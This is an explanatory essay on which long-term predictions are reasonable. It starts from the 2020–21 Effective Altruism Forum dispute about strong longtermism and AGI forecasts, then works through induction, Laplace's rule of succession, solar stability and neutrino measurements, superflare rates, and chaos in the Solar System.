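# Which Long-Term Predictions Are Reasonable: From the Sun Not Exploding Tomorrow to AGI Within Fifty Years

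## The dispute and the terms it uses

Long-term prediction means trying to say what will happen years, decades or centuries from now. Astronomers do it for eclipses and comets, climate scientists for temperatures, and some economists, engineers and philosophers for human societies and their technology. People disagree about how much to trust these predictions, and they disagree most about humanity's future. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), by Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, calls "the sun will not explode tomorrow" a reasonable prediction and "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical one. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.

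Masrani offered the two examples in self-defence. Critics had been saying for months that Masrani's case against predicting the long-run future would, if it worked, rule out all prediction. Masrani replied that some forecasts are fine, and that the attack concerned only "a narrow kind of long-term prediction", the kind about the future of the human species. Masrani called the AGI forecast "nonsensical", which is a different and stronger charge than "false". On the most natural reading, it means that nobody had grounds for the forecast, so it would have been a lucky guess even if it came true. Masrani was not predicting that AGI would fail to arrive.

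### The exchange of 2020 and 2021

The dispute began over longtermism, the view that how our actions affect people in the far future should count heavily, perhaps most heavily, when we decide what to do. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had defended a strong version of it in a working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In December 2020 Masrani posted *A case against strong longtermism*, an attack on that paper, to the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and careful reasoning.

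A calculation by Greaves and MacAskill shows why prediction mattered so much to both sides. Suppose that a quadrillion people (10^15) are still to come, and that $1 billion of good grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. A $10,000 donation is 1/100,000 of that sum, so it would lower the probability by one in ten billion and save an expected 100,000 lives. The same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would save about three. Masrani (2020) objected that the three came from careful measurement, while the 100,000 came from multiplying numbers "pulled out of thin air", which did not turn them into knowledge.

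Masrani supported that objection with two further arguments. First, he argued on mathematical grounds that there are infinitely many possible futures and no non-arbitrary way to spread probability over them, so the expected number of future people is undefined. The second argument came from the philosopher Karl Popper, who had argued that nobody can predict a history that depends on knowledge people do not yet have. Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with Masrani, published a companion piece on 26 December, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, which put "prophecies about when AGI will take over the world" in a different class from the results of randomised trials.

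The replies ran to dozens of comments. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the argument from infinity proved both too little and too much. Max Daniel, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued at length that it proved too much, since it would forbid him to estimate the turnout at his own Christmas party. Astronomers can predict some things far ahead, so he then asked which kinds of prediction longtermism needs and whether those are feasible, a question that shaped the rest of the debate. In the thread under Masrani's post, he took the view that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind" as subjects for probabilistic prediction.

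Masrani promised an answer within a few weeks and eventually wrote three more essays. The first, *Proving Too Much: A response to the EA forum* (February 2021), defended the argument from infinity and denied that it had absurd consequences. On 1 March Masrani (2021) turned to the claim that the rules of probability are laws of rational thought. In May MichaelA (2021) wrote in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)* that the original essay "basically says we can't predict anything ever". Masrani pointed to the February essay, which MichaelA had not read and doubted would help. The sentence about the Sun and AGI comes from the last essay, which is mostly an answer to Daniel. When the set was complete in July, Masrani thanked Daniel, Cotton-Barratt and other critics in *A Sequence Against Strong Longtermism*, which would not have existed without them.

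### Basic terms

A *forecast*, or prediction, is a claim about the future that is definite enough to check afterwards. "It will rain in Leeds on Saturday" is a forecast, but "The weather will be interesting" is too vague to be one. The *horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, so the Leeds forecast, if made on Thursday, has a horizon of two days. There is no agreed number of years that makes a horizon long. Greaves and MacAskill had in mind effects more than 100 or even 1,000 years away, and Masrani's rhetoric is often directed at claims about the next billion years. Fifty years is short by comparison, so an argument that works against billion-year forecasts may not work against fifty-year ones.

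Forecasters usually attach a *probability* to a prediction, and in this debate the word usually means a degree of belief, or credence. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 would regard 70 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. This reading makes sense of probabilities for one-off events because it doesn't require repeated trials. The two camps disagree about whether everyone is obliged to have such numbers. In the February essay, Masrani distinguished three ways to take a probability: as a property of the world, as what a rational agent should believe, or as an assumption that is useful for some purpose. Masrani favours the last. On this view, each face of a die gets one-sixth because that number is useful, and a die dropped into sand might call for different numbers. Anyone who thinks this way can decline to give AGI a number. Elliott Thornley had already replied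 in the thread that people who refuse to assign probabilities leave themselves open to sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Another commenter, brekels, answered that the betting argument shows only that your numbers must be consistent if you have them and will bet on them, not that you must have them.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Take all the days on which a forecaster said 70%: if it rained on about seven in ten of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A person can manage this while knowing very little, for instance by quoting the yearly average every morning, so forecasters also use the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are four days of rain forecasts:

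| Stated probability of rain | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | rain (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | rain (1) | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | dry (0) | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | dry (0) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.70, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.175. That is better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 0.5 every day. Most of the 0.175 comes from one confident mistake on the third day.

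In a comment on Chugg's *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Linch proposed using this kind of record to decide whose probabilities to trust, and added that people who are inaccurate when they say one in ten should not expect to be believed when they say one in ten billion. Chugg preferred to judge the arguments directly. In the other thread, brekels raised the practical difficulty that the future happens only once. Someone who makes fifty-year forecasts waits half a century for the first result, while a weather forecaster collects hundreds a year.

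A *law* is a regularity that holds everywhere and always, given stated conditions. Near the Earth's surface, if air resistance is negligible, a dropped stone speeds up by about 9.8 metres per second every second, and it will do so in the year 3000. A *trend* is a direction of change over some period, and it can stop when its causes change. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades because engineers kept finding ways to make them smaller, which no law of physics guaranteed. This pattern is called Moore's law, but it is a trend. Masrani thinks Daniel missed a difference in kind between astronomical and climate predictions, which rest on laws, and predictions about AI, which rest only on trends.

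The last pair of terms is Popper's. A *conditional prediction* has the form "if X happens, Y will follow", such as "if you hold this pan of water at 100 °C at sea level, it will boil". An *unconditional prediction*, such as "this pan will boil at noon", has no "if", so it also depends on someone heating the water. Popper called unconditional predictions about history prophecies, and thought that scientific predictions are conditional. Daniel replied that longtermists could accept that restriction. They too can say that if Moore's law continues, computing power equal to a brain's will cost a certain amount by a certain year.

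"We will have AGI in the next 50 years" and "the sun will not explode tomorrow" are both worded unconditionally. If only one is a prophecy, the difference must be in how safely each speaker can leave out the conditions, not in the wording. Masrani partly acknowledges this in a footnote on the return of Halley's Comet, which lists the "weak assumptions" behind that forecast: that no asteroid gets in the way, that we are right about gravity, and that the Sun does not explode.

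### Three strengths of the futility thesis

The *futility thesis* is the claim that nobody can have rational grounds for long-term forecasts, especially those about humanity's future. It has three versions, which differ in strength, and some of the misunderstandings on the Forum arose because critics were answering one version while Masrani was defending another.

- No long-term prediction is possible, about anything.
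- No long-term prediction about human history is possible.
- No long-term prediction is possible where the outcome depends on knowledge that people have yet to acquire.

Three forecasts show how much these versions differ. Only the first version rules out predicting that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. The second rules out predicting that there will still be armed conflicts in fifty years, because that is about human history, but the third allows it, because it does not seem to depend on any discovery. All three rule out predicting that doctors will be able to cure Alzheimer's disease in fifty years, because a cure needs knowledge that nobody has.

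Masrani's essay of December 2020 contains the first and third versions in neighbouring paragraphs. He wrote that common sense tells us "we cannot predict the future, in expectation or otherwise". Taken literally, that covers even tomorrow's weather, so MichaelA's reading is understandable. In the next paragraph Masrani is much more careful, and limits the impossibility to the course of human history "when that history depends on future knowledge".

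Masrani does not hold the first version, though that sentence may suggest he does. When a commenter called axioman said in the thread that one could be fairly certain the Sun will exist in 1,000 years, Masrani agreed that long-term prediction is possible in "certain rare cases", usually astronomical ones, where the system is cyclical and little outside disturbs it. The last essay even accepts a forecast that two moons of Uranus will collide in a million years.

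In that essay, Masrani asserts the second version, with its "narrow kind" of prediction about the human species. The supporting argument comes from Popper, who claimed less. In the passage Masrani quotes, Popper says that the argument refutes historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events. A ban on all long-term forecasts about humanity requires the further claim that new knowledge affects nearly everything about our future that anyone would want to forecast. That claim may be right, but Popper's premise is only that knowledge influences history strongly, and the armed-conflicts example suggests that new knowledge leaves a fair amount unaffected.

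A few lines later Masrani softens the position again, saying that extrapolating a trend is sometimes acceptable and that the mistake is to carry it "arbitrarily far into the future". This makes the difference a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with Masrani's insistence elsewhere that it is one of kind. The quoted phrase also leaves open whether fifty years is too far.

So Masrani is best read as stating the second version and arguing for the third. The difference matters less for the AGI example, because AGI falls under both versions if building it requires discoveries that nobody had made by 2021.

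### What else separates the two examples

Masrani meant to contrast a prediction based on physical law, that the Sun won't explode tomorrow, with one based on extrapolation, that AGI will arrive within fifty years. The two predictions also differ in at least two other ways, either of which could make the first seem sober and the second silly.

The most obvious difference between the two forecasts is their horizon. The Sun forecast reaches one day ahead and the AGI forecast about 18,000. Suppose an imaginary event has a constant one in 20,000 chance of happening on any given day. It is reasonable to predict both that the event will not happen tomorrow, which is 99.995% likely to be right, and that it will happen in the next fifty years, which is about 60% likely to be right.

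The other difference is that the Sun forecast is about something persisting, while the AGI forecast is about something new appearing. On any subject, a forecast that things will stay as they are for another day is nearly always right, even if the forecaster understands little about it. Someone who had never heard of nuclear fusion could correctly predict that the Sun won't explode tomorrow.

A fair comparison uses the same horizon for both predictions, so the fifty-year AGI forecast should be compared with "the Sun will not explode in the next fifty years". Masrani's contrast probably survives this change, since axioman's thousand-year version of the Sun prediction already looked safe. But "Nobody will build AGI tomorrow", said in 2021, was a reasonable prediction about human history and human knowledge. Masrani can accept this, because the futility thesis concerns only long horizons. Still,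 it shows that a forecast can be about people or discoveries without being nonsensical, so the sceptic has to explain at what point between one day and fifty years such forecasts stop being reasonable. Axioman guessed that our ability to predict declines steeply as the horizon lengthens, without dropping to zero at any particular date.

Like the forecast that the sun won't explode tomorrow, "we will not have AGI in the next 50 years" predicts that things will stay as they are. But if there are no grounds for saying how likely AGI is in that period, there are none for saying how likely its absence is, because the two probabilities must add up to one. Someone who calls the forecast of AGI nonsense, then plans a career, a pension or a research budget as if they could count on AGI not arriving, has taken a view on its probability.

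## Why the Sun will not explode tomorrow

Most people would say they expect the Sun to be there tomorrow because it always has been. An astrophysicist can give a much better reason. The difference between the two reasons hardly matters for a forecast about tomorrow, but it matters a great deal for one about the next fifty years.

### Counting sunrises

People who expect the Sun to rise tomorrow because it always has are making an inductive inference, which uses observed cases to draw a conclusion about unobserved ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, the philosopher David Hume set out the problem with such inferences in 1739 and again in 1748. They all assume that nature is uniform, so that new cases will resemble old ones. Logic does not guarantee this, because there is no contradiction in a Sun that shines for billions of years and then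 stops. Appealing to nature's past uniformity does not help, because arguing from the past to the future is another inductive inference. Skillful Reasoning's *Hume’s Problem of Induction*, a teaching text, describes a man who concludes from every past sunrise that the Sun won't rise tomorrow. If we object that his method has always failed, he can use the same method to conclude from those failures that it will work next time.

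Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume's problem of induction. The problem applies to forecasts based on physics as much as to those based on counting past cases, because physicists also assume that gravity will work tomorrow as it does today. It therefore gives no reason to trust one forecast more than another, and anyone who makes forecasts has to do so without an agreed answer to it.

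If the past is some guide to the future, a count of past sunrises is some evidence that the Sun will rise tomorrow. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how strong this evidence is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). His method is to list the possible causes of the observed events, weight each by how well it explains them, and average their predictions.

He begins with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. Two white draws were certain if both balls are white, and had a probability of 1/4 if only one is. The first case is therefore four times as likely as the second, so their probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that the next ball is white is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

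Sunrises work the same way, except that there is a whole range of possible causes instead of two:

1. Let p be the chance of a sunrise on any given day, the same every day. Nobody knows p, so treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start.
2. If the chance is p, the probability of n sunrises in a row is p^n. After n sunrises, then, each value of p gets a weight proportional to p^n, which favours values close to 1.
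3. The weights must add up to one. The area under the curve p^n between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the weight of each value is (n + 1) × p^n.
4. The chance of one more sunrise is the average of p under these weights. That is the area under (n + 1) × p^(n+1), which is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This result is the *rule of succession*. Laplace dated the beginning of history to 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and assumed the Sun had risen on every one of them. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to one in favor of a sunrise tomorrow, or about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of no sunrise.

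To forecast further ahead, we need the chance of k more sunrises in a row. Averaging p^k instead of p in the last step gives (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). Fifty years contain about 18,262 days, so the formula gives about a 1% chance of at least one missed sunrise in that time. Over the next 5,000 years, it gives a chance of one half, which nobody who knows any astronomy believes.

The answer also depends heavily on how many past sunrises we count. A thirty-year-old counting only those in their own lifetime would estimate a chance of more than 60% that the Sun fails within fifty years. If we count from the formation of the Earth, about 4.6 billion years ago, the chance falls to about 1 in 90 million. The starting assumptions matter even more than the count. Laplace mentions that the naturalist Buffon had used the same 5,000 years to put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 2^1,826,213, a number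 with more than half a million digits.

A more basic problem is that the rule treats each day as a fresh draw from the same urn, which is often wrong. Bertrand Russell's example was a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. The rule would give the chicken its highest odds of being fed on the morning it is killed. Laplace himself immediately added that the odds of another sunrise are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that "nothing at the present moment can arrest the course of it". People have since applied the rule to AGI, counting years of research instead of mornings, but nobody has a comparable mechanism to base that forecast on instead.

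### What holds the Sun up

The Sun is a ball of gas so heavy that it would crush itself if it were cold. Gravity pulls each layer towards the centre, but the gas below the layer is at a higher pressure than the gas above, and this difference pushes the layer outwards with equal force. The two forces must match extremely closely. If gravity were stronger by one part in a million, the surface would sink by about 1,000 kilometres in the first day.

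Fusion keeps the gas hot. Hydrogen nuclei in the core join to make helium, and they do so faster at higher temperatures. A core that was 1% hotter would release about 4% more energy. The core can expand, which stops the added energy from driving more and more fusion until the Sun explodes. Extra heat raises the pressure, so the core swells and lifts the layers above it. Lifting them takes energy, which the gas supplies by cooling, and so fusion slows down again. If the core becomes too cool, the weight above squeezes the gas and heats it, and fusion speeds up.

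The core ends up cooler than it was before the extra heat arrived. When a ball of ordinary gas held together by its own gravity settles, its heat energy K and gravitational energy U (which is negative because pulling the gas apart would take work) satisfy 2K + U = 0. The total energy, K + U, is therefore −K, so adding energy makes K fall. The gas loses heat because it uses energy to lift the weight of the gas above it, which water heated in a kettle doesn't have to do.

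Three timescales show how quickly different things could go wrong.

| Timescale | What it measures | Value for the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Free-fall | Time to collapse if all pressure vanished | About 30 minutes |
| Thermal | Time the Sun could shine at its present rate on gravitational energy alone, by shrinking | About 30 million years |
| Nuclear | Time for the core to use up its hydrogen | About 10 billion years, of which 4.6 billion have passed |

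The free-fall time is short, so a serious imbalance between gravity and pressure would show within about half an hour, and none ever has. The thermal time is so long that no change in fusion today could matter much by tomorrow. If fusion stopped, the Sun would go on shining for millions of years. If it doubled, the extra energy released by tomorrow would be about one ten-billionth of the heat the Sun already contains. Each cubic metre of the core produces only about 280 watts, roughly as much as a compost heap, and the Sun is bright because the core is so large.

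A star can explode as a supernova only if this self-regulation fails, and astronomers know of two main ways that happens. A star born with at least about eight times the Sun's mass eventually builds up a core of iron. Fusing iron releases no energy, so nothing replaces the heat the core loses, and the core collapses in less than a second. The other way begins with a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a smaller star. Its pressure hardly depends on temperature, so extra heat does not make it expand. If it takes enough matter from a companion star to approach 1.4 times the Sun's mass, its carbon can ignite and blow it apart.

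The Sun is too light to explode through core collapse, and it has no companion star to trigger the other main kind of supernova, the explosion of a white dwarf. Billions of years from now, when the Sun is a red giant, its core will become dense enough to behave like a white dwarf. Helium in the core will then ignite in a runaway reaction lasting minutes, but the energy will go into expanding the core, and the Sun will survive.

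We can also use this knowledge to estimate how long the forecast will hold, which we couldn't do by counting past sunrises. According to the standard theory, as described in *Solar neutrino physics on the beginning of 2017* (2017), the Sun will slowly brighten until the Earth's oceans evaporate in about a billion years, and its life as a star will end roughly four billion years after that. We can therefore reasonably predict that the Sun will stay much as it is for the next fifty years, but not for the next five billion.

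### Checking the core with neutrinos

Nobody can see the Sun's core. Light from it scatters so often that it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of years to reach the surface, so sunlight is evidence of what the core was doing that long ago. Fusion also produces neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter. They leave the Sun in about two seconds and reach Earth eight minutes later, so they are evidence of what the core is doing now.

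Borexino, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, held 278 tonnes of a liquid that gives off a faint flash when a neutrino hits an electron. Physicists can use these flashes to work out how many neutrinos arrive from each kind of fusion reaction in the Sun's core. Each kind releases a known amount of heat per neutrino, so they can multiply the number of neutrinos by that amount and add up the results to get the core's power. *Status of Direct Determination of Solar Neutrino Fluxes after Borexino* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Maltoni and colleagues, 2023) lists the heat released per neutrino for each reaction. The most important reaction, the fusion of two protons, accounts for about 92% of the Sun's power and sends some 60 billion neutrinos through every square centimetre at the Earth's distance each second.

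The two measurements agree. *Borexino results on neutrinos from the Sun and Earth* (2021) puts the Sun's power at 3.89 × 10^33 ergs per second from neutrinos, with an uncertainty of about 10%, and 3.846 × 10^33 from light. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.) Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues combined Borexino's final data with those of other experiments and found that the power inferred from neutrinos is 1.038 times the power measured from light, with an uncertainty of about 6%. Physicists often assume that the two are equal because this makes their estimates of the neutrino fluxes more precise. The figure of 1.038 comes from an analysis without that assumption, so it can be used to test whether they are equal.

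This match is evidence that the Sun is stable. If the core had begun to fade a thousand years ago, the neutrinos would have dropped off immediately, but the sunlight would look the same because its energy left the core long before. The first sign would have been a large mismatch between the two. *Low-energy (anti)neutrino physics with Borexino* (2015) concludes from the match that the Sun has been stable for the past 100,000 years, and rejects an older idea that changes in the core over such periods had caused major changes on Earth. The same reasoning applies to the future, because the energy that the core is making now has not yet reached the surface. *Solar neutrino physics on the beginning of 2017* infers that the Sun will keep working as it does for at least several hundred thousand years.

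Physicists disagree about how long energy takes to travel from the Sun's core to its surface. *Measurement of neutrino flux from the primary proton–proton fusion process* (2015) uses 40,000 years where other Borexino papers have 100,000, but either is long enough for a fifty-year forecast. The same paper uses the match between the neutrino and surface measurements to limit any unknown source of energy inside the Sun to 4% of the total, with 90% confidence. The imprecision of this comparison is a more serious limit than the uncertain delay. At 99% confidence, the result of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues is consistent with a core producing anything from about 11% less to about 21% more energy than the surface emits. Neutrino measurements can therefore rule out a core that is failing badly, but not a drift of a few per cent. A sudden change is implausible because of the physics of pressure and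 gravity, rather than because of these measurements.

For decades, solar theory seemed to fail this test, because early detectors caught far fewer neutrinos than models of the Sun predicted. The models turned out to be about right, and the error was in particle physics. Neutrinos come in three types and can change from one to another on the way to Earth, but the early detectors could catch only one type.

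### Other stars, and what counts as exploding

Astronomers can also learn how the Sun might behave over long periods by observing many similar stars. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues, 2024) used four years of data from the Kepler space telescope on 56,450 stars with temperatures and brightnesses close to the Sun's, equivalent to observing one star for about 220,000 years. The study found 2,889 superflares, which are like solar flares but much stronger, on 2,527 of the stars. Flares above 10^34 ergs occurred about once a century per star. The strongest solar flare on record, in October 2003, released about 7 × 10^32 ergs, less than a tenth as much.

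A superflare of 10^34 ergs would not destroy the Sun, which gives off that much energy in under three seconds. Taking the Sun apart would need about 10^48 ergs, a hundred trillion times more. Journalists might well call a superflare an explosion, though, and people might suffer badly. An extreme storm of solar particles, which can accompany a flare, could destroy most satellites at once, according to *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026).

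If "explode" includes superflares, the forecast is much less secure, and nobody knows by how much. The 2026 review lists studies of Sun-like stars with rates from one superflare in 130 years to one in 6,000. It also cites an extrapolation from the Sun's own X-ray flares which implies that a superflare comes at most once in a million years. Vasilyev and colleagues had made a similar extrapolation from solar flares in 2024 and got about one in 240 years. Here is what some of these rates would mean if superflares come at random:

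| Average gap between superflares | Chance of one tomorrow | Chance of at least one in fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 130 years | 1 in 47,000 | 32% |
| 6,000 years | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.8% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 365 million | 0.005% |

At any of these rates, we can reasonably predict no superflare tomorrow. Over fifty years, the chance of one ranges from negligible at the lowest rate to serious at the highest.

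Much of the disagreement comes from how studies choose Sun-like stars. Earlier studies kept only stars whose rotation period astronomers could measure. This tends to favor stars with large, lasting spots, which are usually more active than the Sun. The standard method would find the Sun's period correctly only about 3% of the time. The 2024 study included stars with unknown periods, used a lower threshold for detecting flares, and checked the images to make sure each flare came from the right star. It found far more flares than the earlier studies. But about 30% of flaring stars are known to have a companion, which may produce or trigger the flares. Vasilyev and colleagues also accept that flaring stars may differ from the Sun in some way they did not control for.

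Two papers suggest that the Sun is calmer than these stars. *Superflares on Ordinary Solar-Type Stars* (1999) argued that the Sun's superflare rate must be well below average, and perhaps zero, because people would have reported any superflare in the last two thousand years and nobody did. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (Gonzalez, 2025) also lists a low superflare rate among the Sun's unusual features.

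Tree rings and ice cores hold a longer record of the Sun's particle storms, which leave radioactive atoms in them. Vasilyev and colleagues' review lists seven extreme storms and two possible ones in about 15,000 years, or roughly one every 1,500 years. If superflares came every century and usually brought such storms, there would be many more. There may be so few because the Sun produces fewer superflares than the Kepler stars, or because most superflares come without a storm, but the evidence so far doesn't settle which.

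None of this makes a supernova any more likely. Superflares release magnetic energy from near the surface and do not affect the balance inside the star.

### What remains uncertain

On the accepted physics, the chance that the Sun becomes a supernova in the next fifty years is zero for all practical purposes. But the accepted physics might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

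P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it does. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. When a calculated risk is tiny, nearly all the real risk lies in the possibility that the calculation is wrong. For a calculated risk of 10% the correction would hardly show.

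Ord and colleagues divide the flaws in scientific arguments into errors of theory, modelling and arithmetic, and give examples of each. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15. Although they understood the theory, they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. To indicate how common flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

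Solar theory has known faults too. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues recount that for about two decades, models using revised measurements of the heavier elements on the Sun's surface failed to match the speed of sound in its interior. But that dispute is about the Sun's exact composition, and nobody on either side thinks the Sun is about to explode. The case for stability also rests on several independent lines of evidence, and Ord and colleagues stress that each independent argument reduces the remaining doubt. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the whole case is badly wrong therefore seems pessimistic, though any such number is a judgement.

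We also need the chance of an explosion if the theory is wrong. For this we can fall back on Laplace's count, which uses no physics and gives 1% over fifty years. Multiplying that by the one-in-a-thousand chance that the theory is wrong gives 1 in 100,000. The same calculation for tomorrow gives about 1 in 1.8 billion.

The count of past sunrises is biased evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, explain that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet in their own past, however common such destruction may be. Suppose there are a thousand inhabited planets, each circling a star that has an even chance of exploding in any billion years. After four billion years about sixty planets are left, and the inhabitants of each have an unbroken record of sunrises. They would have the same record if their stars had been perfectly safe. Tegmark and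 Bostrom also suggest that our survival alone doesn't rule out a universe in which a typical region is sterilised every 10,000 years and we have been very lucky. Extending the count from 5,000 years to 4.6 billion doesn't remove this bias.

The remedy is to look at things whose destruction would not have killed us. Tegmark and Bostrom mention the other planets of the solar system and the many stars more than ten billion years old. For an exploding Sun, the best such evidence is the rate of supernovae. Our galaxy has roughly two per century and contains at least five billion stars resembling the Sun. Even if every one of those supernovae came from such a star, each star's chance of exploding would be about 1 in 5 billion over fifty years. This limit barely depends on the theory of how stars work, so it holds even if that theory is wrong. It does assume that the Sun is no more likely to explode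 than similar stars. The Sun is unusual in some respects, but the differences in activity that Gonzalez reports mostly make it calmer.

This evidence can't rule out one kind of disaster. Physicists have speculated that empty space might be able to drop to a lower energy, starting in one spot and spreading at the speed of light. We could never see this happen elsewhere, because the light from it would reach us at the same time as the destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how often it could happen. They argued that if such events often destroyed regions of space, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years.

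The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this does not follow. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting any given time is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the rate. The argument would work only for disasters that can also ruin a place before its planets form. Kent's objection is decisive for exploding stars, since a star can't explode before it has formed. It looks weaker for a collapse of empty space, which would prevent later planets from forming as well as destroy existing ones. If the limit does hold for such a collapse, the chance of one over the next fifty years is at most about 1 in 20 million, which is 250 times the limit that supernova counts place on the Sun exploding.

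## How far ahead physical laws allow us to forecast

Physics supports a good forecast of the Sun for the next fifty years and a rougher one for the next five billion. Other forecasts based on equally good physics become unreliable much sooner. Astronomers can name the day in 2061 when Halley's Comet will pass closest to the Sun, but meteorologists, who use the same laws of motion, can't tell whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day next month.

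### From a law to a forecast

A physical law alone isn't enough to predict a particular event. Newton's law of gravitation gives the strength of the pull between any two bodies, but to predict the date of an eclipse, an astronomer also needs the *initial conditions* (the positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon at some moment) and has to assume that nothing else will disturb them much.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that a conditional prediction in science becomes unconditional when we also know that its conditions hold. For example, "If the Moon is here, moving at this speed, and nothing disturbs it, it will cover the Sun on 2 August 2027" becomes "there will be an eclipse on 2 August 2027".

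Popper argued that long-term forecasts are possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". A system is isolated if little from outside affects it, stationary if its make-up and conditions stay the same, and recurrent if it keeps returning to the same states. The system that produces eclipses easily meets all three conditions. The nearest other star is about 270,000 times as far away as the Sun, the masses involved hardly change, and eclipses repeat in a cycle of about 18 years. Popper thought such systems were rare and that modern society was not one of them, so our ability to predict eclipses gives us no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

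Halley's Comet is less regular. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759, and it did. But Ćirković and Walker (2021) point out in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* that its orbital period has varied between 74 and 79 years over the last thousand years or so. The period varies because the planets pull on the comet and other forces act on its nucleus near the Sun. Adding an average period to 1986, the year of its last visit, could therefore give a date that is wrong by a couple of years. Astronomers calculated the date of its next visit, 28 July 2061, by accounting for all these forces.

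Popper's test is too strict to apply to all long forecasts because it requires recurrence, and some good forecasts concern one-time events. The collision between Uranus's moons Cressida and Desdemona, which Masrani accepts as a forecast, can happen only once, and so can the Sun's death. In both cases physicists know the laws and the present state well enough to calculate an outcome that has never occurred. Recurrence matters most to people who don't know the law and have only the pattern to go on, though it also lets everyone else check their methods.

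Meeting the three conditions also doesn't guarantee that a system can be forecast far ahead. The Solar System, Popper's own example, meets them about as well as anything in nature, but astronomers still can't forecast it indefinitely.

### Chaos in the Solar System

Newton suspected that the planets' small pulls on one another would add up until "this system wants a reformation". Astronomers spent most of the next three centuries trying to prove that the orbits were stable. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) describes how these attempts failed. In 1989, Laskar calculated how the orbits would slowly change over 200 million years and found that the motion of the inner planets is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in their starting positions grow exponentially.

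The *Lyapunov time* measures how fast this happens. It is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. If the initial error is δ and the Lyapunov time is τ, the error after a time t is

δ × e^(t/τ)

A forecast is useful until this reaches the largest error we can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives the horizon:

T = τ × ln(Δ/δ)

For the inner Solar System, τ is about five million years. Suppose we know the Earth's position to within 15 metres and give up when the error reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. By then we can't say which side of the Sun the Earth will be on. The ratio of the two errors is 10^10, its natural logarithm is 23, and the horizon is about 115 million years. Laskar uses a slightly faster rate, a tenfold growth in error every 10 million years, which gives 100 million. At that rate, better measurements would help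 as follows:

| Initial error in the Earth's position | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 kilometres | 70 million years |
| 15 metres | 100 million years |
| 15 millimetres | 130 million years |
| 1.5 nanometres | 200 million years |

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so a thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only 30 million years. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 million years would require knowing the planet's position to within less than the width of a strand of DNA. Over fifty years, chaos in the planets' orbits hardly matters, because it multiplies the initial error by about 1.00001.

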